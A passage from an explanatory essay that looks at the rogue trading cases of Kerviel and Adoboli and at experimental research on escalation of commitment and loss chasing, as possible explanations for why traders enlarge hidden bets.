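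The earthquake explains the timing of Leeson's enormous purchases more simply than gambling for resurrection does. His options lost £68 million in five days, and he needed the index to go back up. Gambling for resurrection could explain why he took the risk, since he had little more to lose himself and the bank would bear any further loss. But he already faced dismissal and probably prison at the end of 1993, when the hidden loss was £23 million, and he waited another year before buying on that scale.

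## Jérôme Kerviel and Kweku Adoboli, 2005 to 2011

Jérôme Kerviel lost €4.9 billion of Société Générale's money in January 2008, and Kweku Adoboli lost $2.3 billion at UBS in the summer of 2011. Both men bet on share indices far beyond their limits and used fictitious trades to hide the risk. But they also spent months hiding profits before their final losses, and Kerviel was about €1.5 billion ahead when he began his last and largest bet.

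These two cases suggest that a hidden gain can be as dangerous as a hidden loss. An explanation that starts with a small loss doesn't account for this, because a trader who is secretly ahead has nothing to win back.

### Kerviel's first hidden profits

Kerviel joined the Paris bank in 2000 in a department that processed trades, and became a trader in January 2005. He dealt in turbo warrants, which are options that become worthless as soon as a share or index hits a set level. Like Leeson, he was supposed to offset each trade with an opposite one.

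In the summer of 2005, Kerviel bet €15 million that shares in the insurer Allianz would fall, and recorded a false purchase to hide the bet. According to the Tribunal de grande instance (2010), the Paris court that tried him, he told investigators that he made €500,000 when the price dropped after the London bombings. The bank's internal inquiry, Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), found that his manager noticed an Allianz position that July and reprimanded him informally, but missed the false trades. The inquiry also found that he switched from betting on a rise to betting on a fall only on 21 July, two weeks after the bombings, so his account of the profit may not be accurate.

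Kerviel's false trades had to cancel his real results, so they show what he was hiding. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. The false loss of €22.7 million hid a real gain of about that size. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) lists nine periods between December 2005 and March 2007 in which he used such pairs of trades, all showing a false loss. The bank estimated his unauthorised profits at €180,000 for 2005 and €1.8 million for 2006.

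### Down €2.2 billion, then up €1.5 billion

Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank had no replacement until April. By 24 January Kerviel had bet about €850 million that the DAX, an index of German shares, would fall. The limit for his whole desk of eight traders was €125 million, but it applied to the net position, and his false trades made that position look small.

His main portfolio lost about €16 million in January, made €45 million in February and lost €28 million in March. The January loss is the closest this case comes to a small first loss that leads to ever larger bets, but he had more than recovered it by the end of February. According to the bank's interim findings, he closed his DAX position on 26 February and began building a new one on 15 March, when he was hiding a gain of about €23 million. He may have had larger losses elsewhere by the end of March, since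 accountants queried false futures trades worth €88 million.

Kerviel's new position was another bet that the DAX would fall, but it rose. He traded an average of 1,700 contracts each working day, worth roughly €340 million, until the position passed €30 billion on 19 July. His paper loss reached €2.156 billion that month. He seems to have added to the position steadily rather than by doubling, though a daily average could hide bursts of selling after bad days.

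Margin calls nearly exposed Leeson but did not expose Kerviel, because one office at Société Générale paid each clearing house a single sum for the whole bank every day, and Kerviel's share did not stand out. At the end of July the bank's treasurer for equity derivatives told the head of Kerviel's department about two loans of €500 million to Kerviel's main account. The department head asked only whether Kerviel needed to renew them, and Kerviel replied that he no longer did, because a client had made a repayment.

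In August, fears about American mortgages pushed share prices down, and Kerviel closed the position with an overall gain of about €500 million. In September he started another bet on a fall, which reached €30 billion by the end of October, and he closed it before the end of the year. The table shows his cumulative hidden result over time, combining figures from the bank and the court.

| Date | Open bet on share indices | Hidden result |
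|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2007 | close to zero | gain of €0.02bn |
| July 2007 | €30bn on a fall | loss of €2.2bn |
| End of August 2007 | close to zero | gain of €0.5bn |
| 31 December 2007 | close to zero | gain of €1.5bn |
| 18 January 2008, after margin payments | €49bn on a rise | gain of €0.3bn |
| Just before the bank began selling | €49bn on a rise | loss of €1.2bn |
| After the bank had sold | none | loss of €4.9bn |

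### The €49 billion bet

Between 2 and 18 January 2008 Kerviel bought €49 billion of index futures, reversing his earlier view that the market would fall. A 3 per cent drop would wipe out his 2007 gains. He told police that he expected the market to recover within three months, and that he was still ahead overall until the morning of Friday 18 January. The court's figures support his claim that he was still ahead, since by then the bank had paid €1.2 billion in margin on his January losses, less than his hidden gain from 2007.

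Kerviel therefore bought most of the position while he was ahead. But he traded €11.2 billion of futures, equal to nearly a quarter of the final position, on 17 and 18 January, when his gain had almost gone and the bank's accountants were already questioning him.

The accountants were asking about the profit, which Kerviel had hidden at the end of the year by recording eight false contracts. He later named a small German broker as the other party. Société Générale had no collateral agreement with that broker, so its systems rated the contracts as extremely risky and calculated that the bank needed €2.4 billion of capital against them. Kerviel forged two emails to explain them away. On 18 January he admitted that the contracts were fictitious, but said only that he had been hiding a gain. Investigators discovered the €49 billion position themselves over the weekend.

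The bank sold nearly all of the position between Monday 21 and Wednesday 23 January. According to the Tribunal de grande instance, the paper loss was €2.7 billion before the selling began, and the bank lost another €3.6 billion while it sold. Subtracting the 2007 gain of about €1.4 billion from the total leaves a net loss of €4.9 billion. So 57 per cent of the gross loss arose during the sale, or nearly three-quarters of the net loss if the 2007 gain is set against the earlier losses.

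Société Générale's own sales may well have pushed European prices lower, but it does not follow that the bank caused three-quarters of the loss. A fall of only about 7 per cent was enough to lose €3.6 billion on a position of €49 billion, and Tokyo closed 3.9 per cent down on the Monday before European markets opened. If the bank had waited, every further fall of 1 per cent would have cost it another €490 million.

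### Why a hidden gain can lead to larger bets

A trader cannot declare a hidden gain without revealing how he made it, and nobody could earn €1.5 billion within a limit of €125 million. Martial Rouyère, who ran Kerviel's department, told investigators that the bank would have dismissed Kerviel at once if it had found either the €2 billion loss or the €1.4 billion gain. Rouyère lost his own job over the affair, so he had reason to sound strict. But Claire Dumas, who led the bank's first investigation, took a similar view at the trial. According to Next Finance, she said she would be devastated to find an envelope containing €80,000 in her teenage son's bedroom.

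When Kerviel won back his losses in August 2007, he still had months of false trades to conceal, and he could expect to lose his job if anyone found them.

Nearly all of the profit was also useless to Kerviel except as protection against losses on further bets, and it appears in the court's record of his police interviews as his "matelas", or cushion. He told the bank that he had wanted to release it over several years to meet his targets. Société Générale found that he had already moved €39 million into a share portfolio, where it covered a loss of €36 million and left a small profit. At that rate, releasing the rest would have taken more than 35 years.

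Suppose the oil trader who lost $20,000 in the earlier example had instead made $20,000 on a bet over her limit, and hidden it. If she stakes it all on a coin toss, she ends up with either nothing or $40,000. Either way, she has no loss to explain, and she could not have claimed the first $20,000 anyway. If she wins, she can bet twice as much, again without risking a loss she would have to explain. Gamblers also tend to risk recent winnings more freely than their own money, which psychologists call the house-money effect, but the oil trader has a reason to bet even without this tendency.

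A trader who knows how to hide a gain by recording a false loss can also hide a loss by recording a false gain. When he starts losing money, he can conceal it with a kind of deception he has already used.

### Adoboli's Umbrella

Adoboli worked on a London desk that dealt in exchange-traded funds, funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. He kept some of the desk's profits in an undeclared pool he called the "Umbrella" and released them when he chose. Suppose the desk made $5 million on Monday and lost $2 million on Tuesday. If he declared $2 million on Monday and released the other $3 million on Tuesday, his managers would see profits of $2 million and then $1 million.

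John Hughes, Adoboli's senior colleague on the desk, later described the pool to the FCA, which banned him from the industry in 2014. Hughes learned of the pool in January 2011 and felt "a bit sick", but within weeks he was suggesting how to divide each day's profit between the pool and the official results. In April he asked for some of the money to cover a loss of his own. On 22 June he proposed keeping the pool as the desk's "security". On 7 July he asked whether Adoboli wanted to rebuild it, which suggests they had used up much of it, and on 2 August he was still checking that some was left.

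Hughes believed that both men would lose their jobs if UBS discovered the pool. The pool he was describing held profits, so they risked dismissal before they had any large loss to hide. He said he kept quiet partly because he was complicit.

Meanwhile the desk looked successful. Its revenue was $9 million in all of 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second, according to the FCA's 2012 notice on UBS. Managers expected some increase because they had raised the desk's risk limits, but they did not ask how revenue had grown several times faster than the limits.

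It is less clear how Adoboli's hidden trading began. The false accounting charges went back to October 2008, MyJoyOnline reported. The jury convicted him of fraud over an early period of trading that caused UBS no provable loss. That verdict would fit either a small loss that he quickly won back or a profit that he never declared. His case does show that he was hiding gains for months before the disaster.

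### The bet on a rally

In *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*, the trial judge, Keith (2012), accepted that Adoboli had expected prices to fall until others persuaded him, in the summer of 2011, to bet on a rally. Prices fell. At one stage UBS risked losing as much as $11.8 billion, though this was not its actual loss. Keith said that Adoboli then took larger and larger positions in a desperate attempt to recoup his losses, but gave no dates or sizes for them.

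According to the regulator, finance staff at UBS could leave a result out of a desk's daily figures while a trader corrected an error. In August Adoboli asked them to do this to conceal results totalling $1.6 billion, and the junior employee responsible did not properly challenge him. On 24 August UBS formally asked him to explain a gap of 209 million Swiss francs in the accounts. A risk committee discussed it and decided that no money was at risk, and a week later Adoboli removed the gap from the records.

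On 14 September, hours before his arrest, he sent his bosses what Business Today calls a "bombshell" email, admitting huge losses and apologising for the trouble to come. Like Iguchi, he confessed before his employer had worked out what he had done. But UBS had been questioning him for weeks, and he may have run out of answers. After UBS closed the positions, the loss came to about $2.3 billion.

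### What the two men blamed

According to Mediapart, Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors knew what he was doing, and they denied it. He told police that their passivity had encouraged him to continue and drawn him into a "spiral".

He had a point about the smaller bets. Managers let him bet on the market during the day, which was not his job, and his only punishment for the Allianz position was an informal reprimand. A colleague told investigators that everyone knew Kerviel gambled and won. The bank's own inquiry counted 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, any of which might have exposed it if someone had investigated further.

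None of this shows that Kerviel's managers knew about the larger bets. One junior trader thought 1,000 DAX contracts, worth about €200 million, was the most Kerviel could trade, and his position in July 2007 was 150 times as large. Kerviel told police that his superiors would have made him cut his positions if they had seen them without the false trades.

The Paris court ruled that Kerviel did not have even tacit permission and that the bank's failings did not excuse him, according to City A.M.'s *Kerviel jailed over trading scandal*. The court sentenced him to prison and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest criminal court, annulled part of the appeal ruling and sent it back. In 2016 a court in Versailles cut the damages to €1 million because of the bank's failings. French banking regulators had already fined Société Générale €4 million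 for weak controls.

Adoboli admitted the losses but denied any crime. He said his bosses had encouraged him to take risks, and that he did so on behalf of a bank and colleagues he thought of as family. The Herald reports his claim that staff had pressured him into taking the risks.

The regulator's findings partly support Adoboli. His desk broke its risk limits four times between 23 June and 15 July 2011. One time, the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit while reminding them that they needed permission to exceed the limit. Two other times, no one took specific action. But Hughes, who could have helped himself by blaming his superiors, said he believed none of them knew about the Umbrella or encouraged it.

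Mr Justice Keith accepted that Adoboli began in order to make money for UBS, and that his bonus and career came second. He still sentenced Adoboli to seven years in prison, because a rogue trader is someone who ignores the rules that control risk. The regulator fined UBS £29.7 million.

Both men continued to blame institutional pressure and incentives in later interviews, according to Gulf Analytica's *Rogue Trading Exposed*. Pressure and tolerance can explain why a trader starts to break his limits, especially if he sees that profitable breaches bring little punishment. But both men went to great lengths to hide their largest bets from their managers, so neither pressure nor tolerance can explain those bets.

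### Comparing the cases

Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch (2017), in *Behavioural patterns in rogue trading*, compare Kerviel and Adoboli with Leeson. They apply the criminologist Charles Tittle's control balance theory, which holds that people are more likely to break rules when the control they have over others is out of balance with the control others have over them. The theory may help to explain why Kerviel evaded the bank's checks, since he knew them from his earlier job and for a while had no direct manager. It is less useful for explaining the size of his bets, which went from almost nothing to €30 billion and back twice in a year.

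Rafeld argues in a later dissertation that Adoboli "cloned" Kerviel's fraud. Their methods were similar: both men recorded false trades with other parts of their own bank, or with settlement dates far enough ahead to delay any check. But Adoboli could have discovered the same gaps without copying anyone. UBS had reviewed its controls in July 2008 because of Kerviel. The reviewers found no weakness that a rogue trader could exploit for long, although they suggested a closer look at the exchange-traded funds business.

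The two men's motives probably changed as their results did. None of the three explanations fits Kerviel's bets up to March 2007, when he was usually hiding a gain. Ambition fits them better. He felt the bank looked down on him for his education and career path, and he asked for a €600,000 bonus for 2007, ten times his bonus for 2006. He also told his broker that he was trading for a big client called Matt, who wanted to make a billion and would then recognise Kerviel's worth.

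Loss chasing and escalation of commitment both fit Kerviel's trading from March to July 2007, when he kept enlarging a losing bet that he had chosen himself. Gambling for resurrection adds less to the explanation, because he already risked dismissal for his false trades when he was ahead.

Loss chasing cannot explain why Kerviel started betting again in September 2007 and January 2008, after he had won everything back. Escalation of commitment does not easily explain his January bet on a rise either, since he had spent most of the previous year betting on a fall. The cushion explains these months better. It also suggests an explanation for 17 and 18 January, when it was nearly gone. If Kerviel had come to think of the €1.5 billion as his starting point, he was chasing a loss well before he fell below zero. But accountants were closing in, so he may equally have been gambling for resurrection,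 and two days of trades are too little evidence to tell which.

Adoboli's last weeks look like loss chasing, as Keith's description implies. Escalation of commitment fits them less well, because he was enlarging a bet that went against his own first judgement, if Keith was right to believe him about that. Fear of dismissal could have made him willing to gamble with UBS's money, but he already had that fear while the Umbrella still held money, and by late summer he also had a loss to win back.

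## Experiments on escalation of commitment

Because Iguchi and Kerviel made both the early bets and the later ones, their reluctance to stop could have come from pride in their own decisions, from the money already lost, or from a belief that the market would turn. Experimenters can separate these motives by giving some people a failing investment that somebody else chose. If people escalate to justify their own decisions, those who inherited the investment should find it easier to abandon.

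### Staw's two divisions

Barry Staw published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1976. His 240 students at the University of Illinois each played a financial officer at a company whose income was falling. The company had $10 million to invest in one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The students then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

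Some students chose that division themselves, while others read that another financial officer had chosen it. Staw also showed some students figures in which the chosen division returned to profit while the other kept declining, and showed the rest the reverse. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 American adults recruited online. The table shows how much of the $20 million each group gave, on average, to the division that received the first investment.

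| Who made the first decision | How that division then performed | Staw (1976) | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Badly | $13.07m | $8.41m |
| The participant | Well | $9.18m | $11.49m |
| Another officer | Badly | $9.43m | $6.99m |
| Another officer | Well | $8.35m | $9.02m |

In Staw's experiment, students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it nearly two-thirds of the new money, $3.64 million more than students gave to a failing division someone else had picked. When the division had done well, students who had picked it gave it only $0.83 million more than students who had not.

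Staw's explanation was self-justification, the wish to avoid admitting a mistake. Students who had inherited the division, or whose choice had succeeded, had no mistake to admit. This explains why students who had chosen a failing division gave it more money than the other three groups gave theirs. But this extra money was a modest effect, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation between students that remained after allowing for the separate effects of responsibility and results.

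The experiment also cannot show bets growing, because Staw decided how much was invested. He set the second investment at twice the first, and every student had exactly $20 million to allocate. A trader in the same position would be splitting a fixed limit between oil and gas, so he could keep favoring oil but could not increase his total bet.

The students may not have been making a mistake, since a struggling division may be the one that most needs investment. Even students who had not made the first decision themselves gave slightly more to a failing division than to a successful one.

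### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers still use Staw's task, and *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) applied it to a language model. Results with human participants have varied.

Like Staw, Dhanda and her colleagues found that people gave more money to a division they had chosen, though the effect was slightly smaller. But their participants favoured successful divisions over failing ones. Those who had chosen a failing division gave it 42 per cent of the new money and gave the rest to the other division.

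Participants gave a failing division $1.42 million more if they had chosen it themselves, and a successful one $2.47 million more. The difference between these two increases is small enough to be chance. This fits poorly with self-justification, which should matter most after a failure. The participants seem to have favoured their own choices whether or not those choices had worked.

*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more to the division that was doing better. Staw had asked students who made the first decision to write a short justification of it, but Białek and his colleagues dropped this step because writing might also have helped people remember the details. If the writing was what made Staw's students feel committed, his result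 would apply less to a trader with a hidden loss, since nobody asks him to justify a trade they don't know about.

Earlier results had also conflicted with Staw's. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only his crucial condition, in which people had chosen the failing division themselves, and saw no escalation. After the bad news, some participants cut that division's share and others divided the money about equally. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) tested decisions about advertising and product design, and in seven comparisons found little sign that people favoured projects that were doing poorly. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 students and found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that it could happen without them.

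Staw reported that people put more money into their own choice because it had failed. This is the part of his result that most resembles rogue trading, but it is also the most doubtful. There is better evidence for a general tendency to favour one's own choices. That tendency could keep a trader in a losing position for longer, but it does not explain why he would make the position larger after each loss.

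### Pride, sunk costs and the pain of losing

A sunk cost is money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. Economists advise ignoring it, because only future costs and benefits can still change. Psychologists often use the example of a company that has nearly finished developing a product when a competitor launches a better one. Many people would finish the product, although few would start it from scratch. A sunk cost could lead someone to continue even if another person had spent the money.

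*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) tested whether past effort makes people keep a worse option. Participants earned a lottery by completing a task, and the researchers then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Most accepted, but 23 per cent kept the lottery they had earned. People often value a thing more because they own it, but this accounted for only about a third of the effect.

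Prospect theory offers another explanation. Staw's students may have seen the first $10 million as a loss and the failing division as a chance to recover it. *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions* (Morgan and Hansen, 2006) argues that earlier tests failed to separate prospect theory from self-justification because they described the situation differently to different groups. When Morgan and Hansen removed those differences, prospect theory predicted people's choices better than self-justification did.

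People may also stick with a choice because they still think it is right. Someone who picks consumer products presumably likes their prospects and may still like them somewhat after five bad years, while someone who inherits the decision may never have liked them. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, describe an earlier study in which such preferences fully accounted for the effect of responsibility. They also report that a 2012 meta-analysis of many experiments found the effect of preferences too small to do so.

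Doerflinger and his colleagues tested these explanations with a simplified form of poker played for real money. In their first experiment, 51 people each played 100 rounds against a computer. Players paid to reveal each shared card and could quit before any payment. The payments doubled from 10 points for the first card to 160 for the fifth, as in the doubling strategy. In half the rounds, the computer made the early payments and then handed the decision to the player.

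Once the odds of losing are taken into account, players were more likely to continue if they had made the earlier payments themselves. But they were also more likely to quit in the later stages of a round, when the next card cost more. In this they differed from Leeson in February 1995. They could win a bonus of €7.80 at most, and quitting was a normal move in the game that would not lose them a job or a reputation.

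A player might have paid for the early cards because he liked his hand, so the researchers recorded preferences in two further experiments. They also had an algorithm make some of the early payments, either at random or only when the odds justified them. Players still continued more often after their own payments than after the algorithm's payments that were justified by the odds. Liking the initial investment also made them more likely to continue, and so did describing the results as losses instead of gains.

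These are the most useful experiments on the question because they used real money and the researchers could calculate when continuing was a mistake. They suggest that being responsible for the earlier payments itself affects whether people continue, apart from their preferences. Commitment also had a benefit, since players who had not made the earlier payments were more likely to abandon hands worth playing.

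Pride and the pain of losing may reinforce each other. In an experiment that Doerflinger and his colleagues describe, teams of three decided whether to put more money into a failing project. Responsibility for the original decision had a larger effect on this decision when the experimenter presented the consequences as losses rather than savings. A losing trader sees his results as losses every day, which could strengthen any wish to defend his original decision.

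Dhanda and her colleagues also repeated an experiment that was closer to gambling. They asked 568 people to imagine a $10 bet that a bus would arrive soon. Some read that they had placed the bet themselves, and others that they had taken it over from a friend. Who had placed the bet made no detectable difference to their willingness to continue. The bet was small and imaginary, but the result does not support the idea that people stick with a bet mainly because it was theirs.

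If a colleague caused the first loss, Leeson would have had no decision of his own to justify on the first day, but sunk costs and the pain of losing could still have affected him.

### Bank executives and bad loans

Researchers can also study escalation outside the laboratory, in banks, where the sums are much larger. When a borrower struggles, executives decide how soon to admit that the bank may not get its money back. They can make a provision, which sets aside part of the bank's profit to cover an expected loss, and later write the loan off. Until they make a provision or write-off, the accounts can show a bad loan at close to its full value, rather like a trader's position with a hidden loss.

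Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, reasoned that executives who had approved loans would be slower than their successors to admit that the loans had gone bad. They followed 132 California banks for nine years. Departures of senior executives predicted higher loan-loss provisions and more write-offs. Provisions and write-offs did not predict departures, so the banks were not simply dismissing executives after they had reported bad loans.

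But a board may replace executives because it knows that loans are going bad, even if the accounts don't show it yet. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this problem by using Indian banks whose chief executives left only because they had reached retirement age. Their successors still raised provisions for future bad loans and also cut lending. The banks' share prices then fell.

The Indian evidence makes it much more likely that the change of executive caused the change in the accounts, but it does not establish that self-justification had kept the old executives from reporting losses. A new chief executive can blame early losses on the previous one, and low profits in the first year make later years look better. An executive close to retirement may prefer to leave the bad news to a successor, even without pride in the original loans.

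These studies also measure how slowly executives admit losses, which is different from how much they bet to recover them. Daiwa's executives, for example, hid Iguchi's losses without trying to win the money back.

Whatever the old executives' motives were, a person who takes over a position has less reason to protect it, and a bank worried about rogue traders can use this. If Daiwa had given Iguchi's trading and custody records to someone else for a few weeks, that person would have had little to gain from continuing his forgeries.

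The choice of replacement matters, though. *Vicarious Entrapment* found that people who feel connected to the original decision-maker can become committed to that person's failing decision too. John Hughes, who was soon helping to manage Adoboli's undeclared pool of profits, would have been a poor choice to check Adoboli's books. Even an unconnected replacement may not fully prevent escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's experiment, lists mixed results for a 2022 study of whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

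Attempts to reduce escalation can also encourage people to hide problems. In a study of small-business lending, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found that lenders were reluctant to downgrade a struggling borrower when doing so would bring closer monitoring or a new person in charge. Travis Klein faced a similar incentive at Macquarie, where he recorded fictitious trades after his supervisors told him to cut his risk. If a bank adds scrutiny only after a trader reports trouble, he has a reason not to report it. Routine handovers avoid this problem because they happen whether or not anyone has admitted a loss.

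### A trader with no audience

The students in Staw's experiment knew that the experimenter would see their decisions. A trader with a hidden loss does not have to defend his bets to anyone, at least until somebody finds them. If people escalate mainly to look consistent in front of others, we can learn little about him from the experiments.

*Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) tested whether people are more likely to continue a failing project when someone else will see their decision. Participants read about a company that had completed 90 per cent of a product when a rival launched a better one, and decided whether to finish it. Some knew that another player would see their choice before deciding how much money to entrust to them, while the rest knew that the other player would never see it. Among the 1,589 participants, the two groups were about equally likely to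 continue. The odds of continuing were 5 per cent higher for those with an audience, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the results are hard to reconcile with an increase in the odds of more than about a third.

The researchers suggest that people may have internalized how others would judge them and so apply the same standards when alone. If so, self-justification could affect even a trader whose bets are secret. But hiding a choice from another player is very different from forging a bank's records, and the researchers could still see every choice.

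In a related experiment, Dorison and his colleagues found that observers trusted people more for persisting with a failing product. On average, they entrusted 60 per cent of their money to someone who had apparently continued with it and 47 per cent to someone who had apparently given up. An executive who publicly stands by a failing project may therefore gain trust, even if the project loses money. A rogue trader cannot gain trust this way, because nobody knows that he is persisting.

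A trader's reputation depends on the results he reports, so a false entry can protect it for a while without any new bet, as Leeson's month-end entries did. The wish to impress others therefore explains hiding a loss better than it explains betting to recover one. Fear that someone will eventually find the false entry does give a trader a reason to win the money back, but he would have the same reason if a colleague had caused the loss.

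A trader can hide a loss from others but not from himself, so it can still threaten his self-image. If he thinks of himself as a gifted trader, winning the money back would let him go on thinking so. Iguchi and Leeson had time to come to see themselves this way. But Kerviel and Adoboli reversed their earlier bets, so self-image could explain their behavior only if they were defending their talent in general rather than a particular decision. That explanation is much looser than the one Staw tested and harder to disprove.

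Staw has applied escalation of commitment to rogue traders. DuBois, who interviewed him after Adoboli's arrest, explains Staw's research as showing that people find it almost impossible to keep an earlier loss out of their next decision, and so make bad bets when they want to recover the loss. This plausibly describes Adoboli's last weeks, but it is closer to loss chasing than to the need to justify a first decision, because people can also want to recover a loss that somebody else caused.

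Another experiment, by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), may help to explain why bad results do not stop such traders. Participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. Some received clear information about how the product was doing and others received ambiguous information, and then everyone received bad news. Only those who had received ambiguous information increased their spending.

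A trader knows exactly how much he has lost, but the loss is ambiguous evidence about what the market will do next, and past recoveries can make it more ambiguous. Leeson and Kerviel had both recovered from earlier losses, so each had reason to think that a large loss might be temporary. Each could have kept believing this even if he had no need to protect his pride.

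## Experiments on chasing losses

A trader who takes over a colleague's loss has no decision of his own to defend, but he may still want the money back. Researchers have studied the wish to win back losses using hypothetical choices, small bets for cash, and the records of traders and casinos. Most start from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

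### Why a loss can make a bet attractive

Prospect theory's value function measures how good or bad each gain or loss from a reference point feels, where the reference point is often the position a person started from. Researchers usually use the parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, in which a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

The factor of 2.25 means a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, a pattern economists call loss aversion. The exponent of 0.88 means each additional pound matters slightly less than the one before, so losing £200 feels only 1.84 times as bad as losing £100.

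Suppose a woman has lost £100 and can either accept the loss or bet £100 on a fair coin. Accepting the loss has a value of −129.5. If she bets, she ends up either at zero, which has a value of 0, or £200 down, which has a value of −238.3. The bet's average value is −119.1, which is better than −129.5, so she takes it.

Her choice depends on her reference point. If she had accepted the loss and measured gains and losses from her new position, the same bet would offer a gain of £100 (a value of 57.5) or a loss of £100 (a value of −129.5). The average value of −36.0 is worse than the 0 she would get by not betting. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that someone who has not "made peace with his losses" is likely to accept bets he would otherwise refuse.

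The function also predicts how much she will bet. The table shows four possible stakes on the same coin toss.

| Stake | Total if she wins | Total if she loses | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | −£100 | −£100 | −129.5 |
| £50 | −£50 | −£150 | −127.7 |
| £100 | £0 | −£200 | −119.1 |
| £150 | +£50 | −£250 | −129.4 |

Her best stake is almost exactly what she has lost. If she loses again, she is £200 down and her best stake becomes £200, because the function has the same shape at every scale. She doubles her stake after each loss without enjoying risk or expecting to win, like the hypothetical oil trader who bet her whole loss on each coin toss.

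But the attraction is weak. The bet is only 8 per cent less bad than accepting the loss, and she should refuse it if her chance of winning is below about 46 per cent. Garvey, Murphy and Wu (2005), in *Do Losses Linger?*, describe a trader who is $10,000 down and can make a trade with equal chances of winning $10,000 and losing $15,000. They argue that he is more likely to take this trade if he has not come to terms with his loss. With the usual parameters, he would still refuse it. A modest fear of getting caught could easily outweigh such a weak attraction, unless the trader thinks he will be caught anyway.

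### Breaking even and betting with winnings

In 1990, the economists Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson tested how earlier results affect the next bet. According to *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023), they found that people took more risk after a loss only if the bet could bring them back to the reference point, which is called the break-even effect. This fits the table above, where a stake of £50 is hardly better than not betting and a stake of £100 is clearly better.

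Thaler and Johnson also found that people risk recent winnings more freely because losing them hurts less, which is called the house-money effect. This conflicts with the simplest reading of prospect theory, which predicts that people become more cautious when they are ahead. Investors often do show this caution, and tend to sell winning investments too early. They also tend to keep losing ones too long, and the two habits together are called the disposition effect. A theory needs to specify when to expect each reaction, because otherwise it can explain any bet after a gain.

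The house-money effect fits Kerviel's readiness to bet while he was hiding a profit, but not the size of his bets. In *Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020), 12 participants had winnings small enough to lose entirely on the next bet, and 11 of them staked no more than they had won. Kerviel's last bet lost far more than his hidden gain.

### Professional traders after a losing morning

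Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway (2005) compared the mornings and afternoons of futures traders at the Chicago Board of Trade. The traders took above-average risk on 31.2 per cent of afternoons that followed morning losses and 27 per cent of those that followed morning gains. For a trader with 120 losing mornings a year, that is about five more risky afternoons. Leeson, by contrast, increased his Nikkei position more than fivefold in about a month.

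Garvey and his colleagues found a similarly small effect among 150 professional stock traders at an American securities firm. They had records of every trade for a year, more than 1.3 million. After a losing morning, the traders made slightly more trades in the afternoon, and slightly larger ones. On those afternoons, the four measures of risk were between 0.045 and 0.074 standard deviations above each trader's own average. If a trader's afternoons followed a bell curve, the largest of these increases would move him from the 50th percentile of his usual range to about the 53rd.

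Traders took the most risk in the afternoons that followed the worst tenth of mornings. If a turbulent market had caused both the losses and the heavier trading, afternoons should also have been riskier after large gains, but Garvey and colleagues saw no clear pattern there. The traders whose afternoon trading depended most on their morning losses also performed far worse than the others.

These traders typically kept 70 to 80 per cent of their profits but had to pay all of their net losses, so limited liability is a poor explanation for their behaviour. They also had little chance to hide a loss, because they had to close every position by the end of the day and the firm then gave them a printout of their results. Pride may have contributed. Garvey and his colleagues suggest that a trader who finished the day with a loss would have to admit his mistakes to co-workers and supervisors.

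Results from other markets are mixed. According to Garvey and his colleagues, Locke and Mann (2004) also found that futures traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange took more risk after losses. But Merkle and colleagues cite research on the Sydney futures exchange that found the opposite. *Wealth effects and exchange media* (Stivers, Tsang and colleagues, 2020) cites another study in which leading traders in a Taiwanese options market took less risk after mornings when they lost money.

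So not all professionals chase losses, and the average effect is not large. A few traders could still chase their losses hard without making the average large, and rogue traders may come from that group. But the averages do not show whether such a group exists or how large it is.

### Paper losses and realised losses

Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, proposed that people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one. He counts a loss as realised when money, or something else of value, moves from one account to another.

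In his first experiment, participants received cash in an envelope and made four bets on the roll of a die, staking up to $2 each time. They had a one in six chance of winning seven times their stake. After the third bet, one group had to take what they had lost out of the envelope and hand it to the experimenter. The other group only learned how much they had lost. Among participants who had lost all three bets, those who handed over the money cut their next stake by 15 cents on average, while those who kept it for the time being raised theirs by 23 cents.

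This fits the worked example. Handing over the money may lead people to measure gains and losses from a new reference point, and an even bet then looks unattractive. StockCharts' *Paper trading is not serious money* (2019), a column for investors, puts the rise in risk after a paper loss in Imas's experiments at about 20 to 30 per cent, far less than doubling. If a trader raised his bet by 30 per cent after every loss, it would be about 14 times as large after ten losses, compared with 1,024 times if he doubled it each time.

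Merkle and his colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany with 203 participants. They chose that number to have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as Imas's. They then ran two more experiments with different bets, adjusting the payouts to keep the average return about the same. The table shows how participants who were losing changed their stake between the third and fourth bets. The final column gives the probability of a gap at least that large if settling the loss had no effect.

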